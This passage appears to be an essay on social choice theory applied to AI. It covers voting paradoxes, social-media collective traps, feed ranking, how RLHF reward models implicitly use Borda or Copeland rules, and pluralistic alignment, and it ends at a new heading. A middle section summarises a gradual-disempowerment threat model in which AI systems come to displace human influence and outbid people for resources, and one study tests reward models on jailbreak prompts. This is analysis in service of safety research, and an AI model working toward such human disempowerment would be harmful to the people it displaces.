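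In the table, Y wins the election although a majority sides with X on every issue. Scholars call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. It happens because a vote counts the same whether the voter agrees with the chosen side on every issue or only on most. Y's three voters each disagree with Y on one issue, while X's two voters agree with X on all of them, so nine of the 15 opinions favour X.

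But Y isn't obviously the wrong winner. If the five voted on each issue separately, X's whole programme would pass, and voters 1, 2 and 3 would each get their way on one issue instead of two. Suppose everyone judges a programme by the number of issues on which she gets her way. Then a mixed programme, with X's policies on taxes and housing and Y's on transport, beats Y's 2 to 1, with two voters indifferent. But X's full programme beats the mixed one 3 to 2, and Y's beats X's 3 to 2, so the paradox contains a Condorcet cycle.

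We can't infer from the result that voters want Y's policy on any particular issue. A winning party may claim a mandate for its whole manifesto even if most voters don't support any single item in it.

### Discussion takes time

Separate votes on every issue would also require voters to learn about every issue, which few have time to do. Many reformers want people to discuss the issues before they vote. But James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised Deliberative Polls, argues that this creates a trilemma, because it is hard to count everyone's voice equally, involve as many people as possible, and have them all think carefully at the same time.

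*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of processes that can achieve two of the three goals of equality, wide participation and careful deliberation, but fall short on the third. A mass vote is equal and includes almost everyone, but most voters haven't examined the question closely. An online forum can be open to all and have serious discussion, but organised groups and people with more free time can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll gives a random sample an equal voice and time to think, but leaves out the rest of the public.

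Groups miss these outcomes partly because hearing from everyone takes so long. If each of the town's 100 residents speaks for five minutes, the meeting lasts more than eight hours. With 10,000 residents, it would last about five weeks without a break. Tessler and colleagues describe a consultation on how the United States allocates kidneys for transplant, in which patients, doctors and others agreed on a formula with ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

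Arrow's result is a theorem, but Fishkin's trilemma depends on how long it takes people to speak, listen and read, so a technology that reduced that time could make the trilemma less severe.

### Markets and collective traps

Trade handles detailed preferences better than voting does. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues for giving everyone a say in the long-term future, partly to guard against a mistaken moral theory taking control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) One reply is that trade already gives people much of this say. A shopper picks each grocery item separately rather than choosing between two parties' baskets. She shows how much she wants an item by what she will pay, and she doesn't need a majority to agree with her.

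In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defence of markets and democracy, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib add an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. They argue that much of what people know about their own wants and work is hard to put into words, but people reveal it when they choose among real products at real prices. A very capable AI planner could process far more data than a Soviet ministry, but it would still have to get this information from somewhere.

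The reply works for groceries, but it has limits. A rich person can outbid a poor person on a whim, even when the poor person's need is urgent, though redistribution can correct this. The town can't sell each resident her own version of the main street. And the standard proof that competitive markets leave no Pareto improvement available assumes that a purchase affects only the buyer and seller. Economists call effects on anyone else externalities, and social media may have a large one, because the more people use an app, the lonelier it can be not to use it.

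Suppose a student uses an app that would leave her $20 worse off if she alone quit, but $10 better off if it didn't exist. She would keep using it unless someone paid her at least $20 to quit, yet she would pay up to $10 for it to disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and they looked for it among American college students in 2023.

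The main sample had 371 students who used TikTok and 235 who used Instagram. Each student stated how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. She then answered the same question assuming the researchers had asked all participating students at her university to deactivate for pay. Finally, she chose between keeping the platform and having all participating students, including herself, deactivate. She could ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it.

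The researchers told students that a computer would generate the actual offer, and that any selected student willing to accept less would be paid the full offer. Students who overstated their price therefore couldn't raise their payment, but could lose the deal.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Asked to leave when others had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
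| Offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off without the platform | 60% | 46% |

The third row shows that students would, on average, pay to be rid of both apps, although the first row alone suggests that they value them highly. No student can buy that outcome alone, and arranging it privately would require a deal with thousands of others. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

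The researchers also asked users of map apps the same questions, and on average these users wanted to keep the apps. The wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

There are better reasons to doubt the exact sums. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed, so the sample probably overstates how much the average user wants to be rid of it. Students might also have treated the question as hypothetical, because the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and the company that recruited participants had only about 7 per cent of undergraduates registered at the average college.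 However, students put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Fewer than half of Instagram users would be better off without the app, and the average offer was small. Closing TikTok wouldn't be a Pareto improvement either, since about 40 per cent of its users in the sample would not gain. But it would help more users than it hurt, and the winners valued the change enough to compensate the losers.

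In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the trap also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for non-users, because this can attract users. They think this strengthens the case for regulating features that harm non-users.

### What people click and what they say they want

A platform also has to decide what to show the people who stay. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This ranking shows people what they want to see only if that is what they engage with.

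In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

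The preprint by Milli and colleagues reports the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary within the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47), and its political tweets expressed more hostility to the reader's opponents (0.24) and made users feel worse about the other side (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted in political tweets, though for tweets in general it did about as well as date order.

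People's choices can be a poor guide to what they want. People slow down to look at car crashes, for example, but we don't conclude that they want more of them. Economists have traditionally held that choices reveal more than survey answers, since it's easy to say you like calm debate.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets, about twenty of them, by what the user said she wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the reader's own side. Abuse of the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed can therefore give each user what she asks for and still leave citizens knowing less about each other. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one greatly reduced the abuse without filling the feed with the reader's own side. This result is promising,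 but it comes from a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked.

The audit recorded a single moment, so it can't show that feeds cause lasting changes in people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months.

A later study of X with a different design found a similar gap between feeds and stated preferences, at least for some users. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from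 accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

The mismatch was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. When Epstein and colleagues repeated their study, the figure was about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The finding that X promotes values contrary to its users' own is therefore solid only for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and that X's algorithm then shows them more posts like those. The algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and the researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

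### Many agents, each serving one owner

Giving everyone an AI agent that perfectly understood their wishes would help with poor signals but not with traps, and it could create new ones.

Suppose a share costs $100 and ten investors each have an agent with an order to limit losses. One agent will sell if the price falls to $99, the next at $98, and so on down to $90. Each sale lowers the price by $1. Somebody then sells a share to pay for a holiday. The price drops to $99, which triggers one agent, whose sale triggers another, until all ten have sold and the price is $89, although nothing has happened to the company. No investor wanted the crash, but it happened because every agent followed a sensible instruction.

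Conitzer uses the flash crash of 2010 as a real example of algorithms interacting badly. The Dow Jones index of American shares collapsed suddenly, without good reason in the underlying economy, and automated trading played a large part. He calls the full story complicated, so the simple chain of sales above is not a full account of it. He worries that such failures will spread to other domains as people hand more decisions to AI.

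Making each agent more faithful to its owner wouldn't have helped the ten investors. It also wouldn't help in Conitzer's game, where two agents with nearly the right goals reach a terrible result. He notes that the agents will reach this result if both use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that considers only its own agent's payoff. The remedy has to change how the agents interact, for example by letting them make binding promises or by halting trade when prices fall too fast.

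### Institutions that no longer need people

All these failures happen in institutions that still depend on people. Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, says people hold power today mainly as voters and participants in markets. In *AI + Democracy* (2025), she describes two ways they could lose that power. AI could make elections and markets work worse, or the important decisions could move elsewhere while elections and markets continue.

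*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people's work and cooperation. The paper suggests that we underestimate how much this need matters because we have never seen a society without it.

Someone in a rich country can buy coffee whenever she likes because she has money, which she mostly earns by doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy and pay for work is around 60 per cent. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink and people would have less influence over what firms produce. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and willing citizens, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. A government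 that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do either.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even after its followers are gone.

People could lose their influence to AI without anyone planning it and without AI systems rebelling. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival. Firms that profit from AI can then spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process down. In the milder outcome, people are richer than now but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't meet their basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios in general assume AI keeps improving, and this one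 does too.

Goldstein and Salib reply that this account leaves out how democracies respond to pressure. If AI displaced most workers, most voters would demand redistribution because they don't want to starve. The redistributed money would keep them the economy's main customers, so firms would still have to make what they want. Karl Marx also identified real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, but didn't foresee that liberal societies would respond with welfare states.

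They also reject the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. In the classic cases, the state owns the oil, earns its income from abroad and needs only a few people to extract it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on them to pay the tax. Even if one company owned everything, a leader who needed a majority of votes could win them by taxing or seizing that company. Norway's government still answers to voters, although the state largely controls the oil industry.

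Redistribution seems likely while elections still decide who governs, and Kulveit and colleagues give that possibility too little weight. But the two sides disagree about whether elections would keep that power. A company that owned all the AI labour would have enormous means to influence voters and officials, so seizing it might be harder than Goldstein and Salib suppose. Norway is also an imperfect test, because it still needs its citizens' work.

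Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human work would necessarily lose its value. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, if AI is used for very valuable work, well-paid jobs could remain for people. They accept that this could reverse if AI and people compete for scarce resources such as energy, so the argument doesn't guarantee that wages would stay high.

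Goldstein and Salib think democracy would need new rules if AI systems could vote. AI systems are cheap to copy, so whoever could afford the most computing power could run enough copies to decide an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that only carry out a person's wishes, since these would duplicate their owner's vote, and perhaps capping the combined vote of AI systems that have their own preferences.

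## Which voting rule is hidden in the training of language models?

The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training are in effect voting on how it should behave. When they want different things, fitting a reward model to their comparisons acts as a voting rule that determines whose wishes prevail, even if nobody at the company chose one. As mentioned earlier, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that under idealised conditions this rule is the Borda count.

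### How comparisons turn into Borda scores

Reward models normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the predicted chance that a person prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the Bradley–Terry loss:

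loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a 90 per cent chance, and 2.30 if it gave the winner a 10 per cent chance.

Now let the town's 100 residents judge their three street plans two at a time, and put no restriction on the scores. In the original profile, 60 residents prefer B to A, 60 prefer C to A and 65 prefer B to C. If we raise B's score slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to

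[σ(r(B) − r(A)) − 0.60] + [σ(r(B) − r(C)) − 0.65]

This must be zero when the loss is as low as possible, so B's two predicted win rates must add up to 1.25, an average of 62.5 per cent. The same calculation gives averages of 47.5 per cent for C and 40 per cent for A. These averages are the Borda scores (125 for B, 95 for C and 80 for A) divided by two, because each plan is in two contests.

We still need to show that a plan with a higher average win rate has a higher reward. If we count a plan's contest with itself as a 50 per cent win, all three plans face the same opponents. Against the same opponents, a plan's predicted win rate depends only on its reward and rises with it, so the plan with the higher win rate must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

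For the town, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.61 for B.

| Comparison | Residents' votes | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 65% |
| C over A | 60% | 55% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |

The model is off by five percentage points on every pair, because no set of three scores can match all three shares at once. But it matches each plan's average share exactly.

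The next stage of training uses these scores to change how often the language model gives each answer. In theory, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k × score) and rescales, where k is larger if the developer lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the model starts out recommending each street plan a third of the time. With k = 1, it recommends B 45 per cent of the time, C 30 and A 25. With k = 5, the figures are 85, 11 and 4, so the plan that 40 residents like best almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, but Stanford's chapter shows that, under similar assumptions, this method also favours answers in the order of their Borda scores.

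### Which answers Borda favours

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret an answer's Borda score as the share of other answers that an annotator ranks below it, averaged over all annotators. No annotator's share can exceed 100 per cent, however badly she needs the answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The poorer students need this information far more than the others mind seeing it. But the reward model gives answers that mention the grant a low score, because most comparisons favor answers that leave it out. The researchers add that the other extreme, letting the people with the strongest feelings decide, could be dangerous.

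The difference doesn't matter when people's departures from the average benefit are random and follow the same pattern for every answer, because Borda then ranks the answers by average benefit. Developers have roughly this case in mind when they treat disagreement as error. In the Pell Grant example, the departures follow a different pattern because they depend on which students need the grant.

Borda also has some appeal because it favours answers that most people find acceptable, such as the daytime closure in the town, and marks down answers that please one faction and annoy another. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. People may reasonably want a compromise from a chatbot that explains tax policy and something less cautious from one that writes poems.

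### A small change in the data, a different rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. A 51 to 49 split then counts the same as a unanimous vote. An unrestricted reward model that learns from these labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

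Majority labels leave the order unchanged in the town's original profile, where B wins two contests, C one and A none. In the 21-voter election where Borda and Condorcet disagreed, raw votes would put B on top because B won on Borda, while majority labels would put C on top because C won all three of its majority contests and B only two. In the cyclic profile, each plan wins one contest, so all three tie. Cleaning the data with majority labels therefore means choosing between voting rules that people have argued over since the eighteenth century.

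The result also depends on how the developer picks pairs. In theory, an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, so it depends on which rivals are likely to be drawn. According to Stanford's chapter, real projects may show annotators too many long or controversial answers and give different pairs to different groups of annotators. People's choices also may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. With such problems, training might not follow any recognisable voting rule.

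Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data. Half of the simulated judges valued some options highly and the other half gave those options no value. The learned scores closely followed Borda and differed from the average benefit, as the theorem predicts.

They also trained reward models on real comparisons of chatbot answers, which the AI company Anthropic had published. In half of the data, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. They then tested each reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

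| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which standard an annotator had used, so a very helpful answer could score well even when it was harmful. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that annotators judged the answer by different standards. In one version, rating answers by the bottom of their range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 per cent. In another, the jailbreak figure fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent and accuracy fell by two points.

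This is good evidence that merging two standards into one score has a drawback in reward models trained on real data. It is weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because the annotators had different instructions but may have had the same values. The experiment also didn't test whether the language-based reward models ranked answers by Borda score, or how chatbots trained with them would behave.

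### Copies that change the winner

Suppose 60 annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B. Someone then adds a slightly clumsier rewording of B, which everybody ranks just below B. If an answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it, A gets two points from each of its 60 supporters, or 120. B gets one point from each of those 60 and two from each of the other 40, or 140. B now wins, although 60 of the 100 annotators still prefer A to both versions of B.

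If annotators split about evenly between two nearly identical answers, A stays ahead, by 120 to 90. But even an indistinguishable copy can change the result when there are more answers. In the town's cyclic profile, A narrowly wins under Borda. Adding an exact copy of C creates a second plan that beats A and loses easily to B. If a tie counts as half a point for each plan, B now wins with 169 points, ahead of C and its copy with 147 each and A with 137.

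Other rules can go wrong in the opposite direction. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Under plurality, its support splits into 26 and 26 per cent, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48. Language models produce similar duplicates all the time by paraphrasing answers. The number of versions of an answer in the data may have little to do with how much people like it.

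In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies of answers and proposed giving them less weight. Their method represents each answer as a point in a space, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The training loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers.

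They illustrate this with a square that has answers at three of its corners. The bottom-left and top-right answers have weights of 0.375 each, and the bottom-right answer, which lies between them, has 0.25. If we add a near-copy of the top-right answer a little to its left, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the bottom-left answer falls to 0.34 and the bottom-right to 0.24. The copy therefore takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles.

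This works well for the copy of C. If C and its copy each get half of C's original weight, the order A, B, C returns. But B still ranks above A after the clumsy rewording of B is added. If A has half the weight and the two versions of B have a quarter each, B's weighted win rate is 57.5 per cent and A's is 55. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people who value two answers almost equally choose between them almost at random, and here everybody chooses B over the rewording.

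The weights also depend on the embedding, the distance measure and what the developer counts as the space of possible answers. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding, though they mean opposite things. The method that Procaccia and colleagues propose therefore still relies on the developer's judgement about which answers are the same, but it makes that judgement an explicit part of the calculation.

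Procaccia and colleagues tried the weighted method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard reward model gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance. When near-copies were added, descriptions about art scored highest instead. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The test shows that copies can change which answers a trained reward model scores highest, but the annotators were simulated, and the researchers say the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

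### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

So far, each answer's score could be set independently of the others. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from the same set of parameters. Unlike Borda, it can therefore score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

For example, suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its formality and its accuracy by a weight each and adding the results. All 100 annotators value accuracy. Sixty of them like formality, and the other 40 dislike it just as much. The annotators make three kinds of comparison.

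| How the first answer differs from the second | Share who prefer the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 point more formal | 60% |
| 3 points more formal, 1 point more accurate | 60% |
| 0.1 points more accurate | 100% |

The 40 who dislike formality reject the first answer in the second row, because a point of accuracy doesn't make up for three points of formality. To fit the first row alone, the model needs to give formality a weight of about 0.41. With that weight, it would predict from formality alone that 77 per cent prefer the first answer in the second row. Only 60 per cent do, because the same 60 people like formality in both rows, and a larger difference in formality doesn't add to their number. The model can correct its prediction by giving accuracy a negative weight.

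The unanimous votes in the third row pull that weight up only weakly, because the two answers are so alike. If the first two kinds of comparison are ten times as common as the third, the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for formality and −0.60 for accuracy. The model then gives the more accurate answer in the third row a lower score, even though all 100 annotators preferred it.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models of this weighted-sum kind. They showed that, for a broad family of losses that includes Bradley–Terry, these models can violate unanimity (Arrow's weak Pareto condition) even when every annotator compares every pair. All the standard voting rules meet this condition when they pick a winner from full rankings. Complete agreement is rare among real annotators, as Halpern and colleagues point out, but it is the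 clearest signal annotators can give.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way. They also showed that weighted-sum models respect unanimity in an idealised setting where the compared answers differ by equal amounts and the differences point evenly in all directions. The three rows above are far from this, since the answers in the second row differ about thirty times as much as those in the third. The result suggests that developers could reduce the risk by choosing pairs whose differences are more even in size and direction. These theorems establish what can happen, but not how often a commercial reward model overrules a unanimous view. Many commercial models also adjust the features during training, which the weighted-sum analysis leaves out.

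### What comparisons can't reveal

Even if a developer avoids all these problems, comparisons may not contain enough information to find the answer with the highest total benefit.

People's inconsistency helps a little. Someone who strongly prefers one answer will choose it nearly every time, while the choices of someone who hardly cares will be close to random. Suppose each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and she chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (benefit from x − benefit from y)), where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. If people choose their worst answer over their best one time in a hundred, β is about 4.6.

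In a hypothetical group of 100 people, ten get a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from answer Y. The other 90 get nothing from X and about 0.048 from Y. X has a total benefit of 10, more than twice Y's total of 4.3. The ten choose X 99 per cent of the time, while the 90 choose Y about 55 per cent of the time, so the comparisons split 50–50 overall. A second group with X and Y swapped would produce the same split, so no amount of this data can show which answer has the larger total benefit.

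This happens because the curve σ flattens out. The ten people's benefit is about 21 times as large as the others', but it moves their choices only nine times as far from a coin toss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this example into a general limit. If there are many answers like Y and only one like X, and each annotator makes one comparison, every rule can do little better than guess. In the worst case, its total benefit falls short of the best available by a factor of about

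(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 4.6, this limit on distortion is about 2.34, so some groups get less than half the benefit they could have had. For large β, the limit is close to β/2.

| Method | Worst-case shortfall with no limit on drift | With a limit on drift from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
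| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

With β = 4.6 and no limit on drift, the upper bound for RLHF is about 5.5. This is a fairly good guarantee by the standards of voting theory. Borda can fall short by an unlimited factor when voters always choose the option they prefer, even if the preference is slight.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from an unusual case. Most people like answer C best, get a small benefit from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original language model almost never produces C, the limit on drift prevents RLHF from choosing C. RLHF then picks B over A, although A would give far more total benefit. When the pairs that annotators see are related in certain ways, the shortfall has no upper limit.

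Real training may work much better than this case suggests. The case depends on annotators mostly seeing answers that the model would rarely give, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the answers annotators see match those the model gives. They also note that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between anonymous answers, fits the same kind of scores. Its top-ranked model might therefore not be the one that benefits users most.

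Another problem with assuming that everybody has the same β is that an annotator who reads carefully and answers consistently looks the same as one who cares a great deal. The calculation compares benefits between people by how consistent their choices are, which not everyone would accept as a measure of need.

Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can show whether a group is divided or indifferent. Suppose half of one group wants formal answers and half wants informal ones, while nobody in a second group cares. If each person compares one formal answer with one informal answer, both groups split 50–50. If each person makes two such comparisons, each person in the divided group chooses their preferred style both times. In the indifferent group, only half choose the same style twice, by chance. A developer who can tell the groups apart knows whether to look for an answer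 that both sides can accept.

Halpern and colleagues report that, in models like the weighted-sum one, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preferences under mild conditions. The developer can then aim for any welfare function, including the product of everyone's benefits, for which one comparison per person isn't enough. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can do something similar, and the time they take to decide may also show how much they care. But the second comparison helps only if the training method keeps track of which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda, maximal lotteries and many other rules face the same lower limit no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

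### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The method in the table's last row doesn't use scores, which can't represent a cycle. In the town's cyclic profile, a reward model fitted to the residents' votes would put A slightly ahead. Strong training would then push the language model towards choosing A nearly every time, although 65 residents prefer C to A.

A maximal lottery instead assigns probabilities to the plans so that no other plan or mix of plans beats it on average in head-to-head votes. In the cyclic profile, A beats B by a margin of 34, B beats C by 36 and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery gives each plan a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two, which is 36 per cent for A, 30 for B and 34 for C. Against A, the lottery loses by 34 when it draws B and wins by 30 when it draws C, so its average margin is 0.30 × (−34) + 0.34 × 30 = 0. Its average margin is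 also zero against B and against C.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and a third model, trained on human comparisons, predicts which answer people would prefer. The developer trains one of the answering models to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent, usually by having it compete with versions of itself. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how it answers. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

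The guarantee in the table is good because, at the equilibrium, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest total benefit. A model that gave people very little benefit couldn't win that often. Gölz and colleagues show that the equilibrium model's shortfall never exceeds the limit that applies to every method with one comparison per annotator, whatever the starting model and however the developer picks the pairs.

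The method also handles copies better. In the example with the clumsy rewording, A beats both versions of B and gets a probability of 100 per cent. Exact copies of an answer never affect the total probability of the other answers. But Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can still change the lottery, even if they are extremely close to the original.

A maximal lottery mixes answers only when no option beats all the others, so its randomness isn't a way of sharing influence. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, it picks the majority's answer every time. In the town's original profile it always picks B. Drawing one ballot at random would give the 49 per cent their due share, but it would also sometimes pick unpopular answers. The guarantee from Gölz and colleagues is about total benefit, and they say that high average benefit is not enough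 for a group with varied preferences.

### Choosing the rule in the open

Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately instead of accepting the one implied by the loss. In one proposal, several people rank the answers to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. The developer could pick a rule that resists copies, or one that ignores them altogether.

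In another proposal, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with particular characteristics would rate an answer. The system simulates ratings from a representative sample of the people affected and uses a welfare function, such as the average, to combine them. A more radical version drops reinforcement learning. Whenever somebody asks a question, it writes several answers, predicts how the sample would vote and returns the winner.

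In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, which members of the public have sometimes helped to write. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters, ranking the answers on each one separately and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that a weighted-sum reward model could violate unanimity by scoring an answer above a rival that is both more helpful and less toxic.

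These proposals would let people see the voting rule and argue about it, but each has a drawback. Having several people rank every set of answers costs more than asking one. Simulated panels are cheaper, but if the system predicts low-income students' opinions badly, it will count opinions they don't hold. Borda can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Conitzer and colleagues also ask who the annotators should be, since many projects have recruited them through online job platforms. They suggest borrowing methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, the panels of ordinary people that some governments consult. Otherwise, even a perfect rule would combine only the preferences of whoever took the job.

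### Different answers for different people

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should sometimes build several AI systems instead of one. They compare this to a group that can't agree on dinner and splits up between two restaurants. Pluralistic alignment refers to methods that preserve a range of views instead of merging them.

One method sorts annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each. Halpern and colleagues describe another, which looks for a small set of reward models that together reproduce the observed votes, without sorting the annotators. In the town, one model for each of the three groups, with weights of 40, 35 and 25, would match the shares of 60, 60 and 65 per cent that no single set of scores could match. The system can then show users several answers, pick the one that suits a particular user, or draw one of the models at random for each reply. Personalisation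 fits a reward to each user, usually by estimating from a few choices how much weight she gives to shared components of the reward.

For much of what people ask chatbots, personalisation seems better than any voting rule. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, they don't need to agree on a length. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant only to the student who needs to hear about it. Halpern and colleagues warn, however, that personalisation may narrow what users read and reinforce what they already think, and some researchers want to limit it for that reason.

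Separate systems can also divide people unnecessarily, and they may conflict if they pursue different goals. Sometimes a split isn't possible, as in Conitzer and colleagues' example of a system that the American federal government uses for all its citizens.

People also have preferences about what other users receive, which Stanford's chapter calls nosy preferences. Someone may want nobody to get instructions for building a bomb, or may object to a chatbot giving her address to a stranger. A personal version of the chatbot doesn't address these concerns, because they are about what everyone else's version does. On such questions, a developer still needs one policy for all users, and therefore some way to combine their preferences.

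## Can AI find a proposal that a divided group will endorse?

When a group needs a single policy, it often does best with an option that most members can accept, like the daytime closure that beat every other plan for the town's main street. But someone has to think of such an option before the group can choose it. Since 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind have published several systems that search for these options.

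These systems all work in roughly the same way. They generate candidate proposals, predict how each member of the group would vote on them, and select a winner by a stated rule. People then judge the result in a real vote, which checks the predictions. For the town, such a system might write fifty street plans and use the 100 residents' comments to estimate how each would rank them. Even if option D were among them, a poor selection rule such as plurality would not select it.

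### A rule for sharing out money

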